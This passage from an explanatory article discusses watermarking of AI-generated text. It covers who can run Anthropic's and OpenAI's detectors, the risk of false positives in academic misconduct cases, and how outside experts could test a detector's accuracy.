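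Google made SynthID-Text available in Hugging Face's software, but developers have to turn it on. Claims that open models already carry watermarks usually treat an available tool as one in use. For instance, *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* says that watermarking "is now occurring" for 150,000 models on Hugging Face, when the software can run those models but does not watermark their text by default.

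In an earlier example from image generation, Stable Diffusion came with a watermarking wrapper that was easy to disable. A default wrapper like this still marks pictures from people who don't mind the label or never look at the code, but it doesn't mark pictures from other programs that load the same weights without it.

Marking only the commercial services could also send some users elsewhere. The analysts Robert Stoneman and Bart Willemsen warn in an Information Age article that more checks on content may lead employees to use tools their employers haven't approved. Another expert in the article expects technically skilled users to edit the text or switch to models without a watermark. Open-weight models make switching easy, although the user needs suitable hardware and may have to accept worse writing. These are predictions, and it is too early to know how many people will switch.

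### Who can check a text

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the general public check text for its watermark. Anthropic accepts applications for access from organisations such as regulators, law enforcement agencies, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some businesses can also check their own Claude output. OpenAI approves research and academic institutions case by case, according to its *Content provenance*.

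OpenAI takes the opposite approach with pictures and sound. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a web page where anyone can check whether an image came from OpenAI's tools. OpenAI added audio in July. The page checks images and audio for a SynthID watermark, and also checks images for signed information about their origin. A picture contains far more data than a paragraph, so it has more room for a strong signal.

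OpenAI is keeping the text detector private because the tool sometimes misses marked text and sometimes flags unmarked text. In Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*, the company says that approved researchers and expert organisations can help it evaluate the detector's reliability and responsible uses. It plans to widen access when people can interpret the results responsibly. An older concern is that a cheat with unlimited access could keep editing an essay until the detector stopped flagging it.

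The computing needed for detection is not much of an obstacle. Aaronson explains in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that a detector for this kind of watermark needs only the text and the key. Anthropic or OpenAI could offer a public web page for checking text without releasing the key, as OpenAI already does for images.

Because access to Anthropic's detector is restricted, a university may qualify to use it while a student it accuses can't run the same test. Simon Cole, a criminologist who studies forensic science, told New University that this could be an issue if the accused couldn't replicate the result or test the detector. He also thinks it would be misleading to present a positive result as proof that a particular person used AI.

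Watermark detectors have an advantage over the classifiers many universities already use. New University cites a 2023 Stanford study in which classifiers flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written. Classifiers rely on style, so they can mistake simple or formulaic English for a chatbot's. A watermark detector tests for a pattern that depends on a secret key, which a writer's style shouldn't systematically match. The 1 percent false-positive rate remains a target until somebody tests it on many kinds of human writing.

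Cole says courts should demand independent evidence of a detector's accuracy, and he expects companies to resist disclosing the algorithm by citing trade secrets. An outside expert could measure the false-positive rate without seeing the algorithm or the key. The expert could submit essays that students wrote before ChatGPT existed, because any flag on those would be a false positive. With 10,000 unrelated essays, the margin of error on a rate of 1 percent would be about 0.2 percentage points. The expert could repeat the test on essays by non-native speakers, or on essays about a single subject, to find out whether some groups of students are wrongly flagged more often than average.
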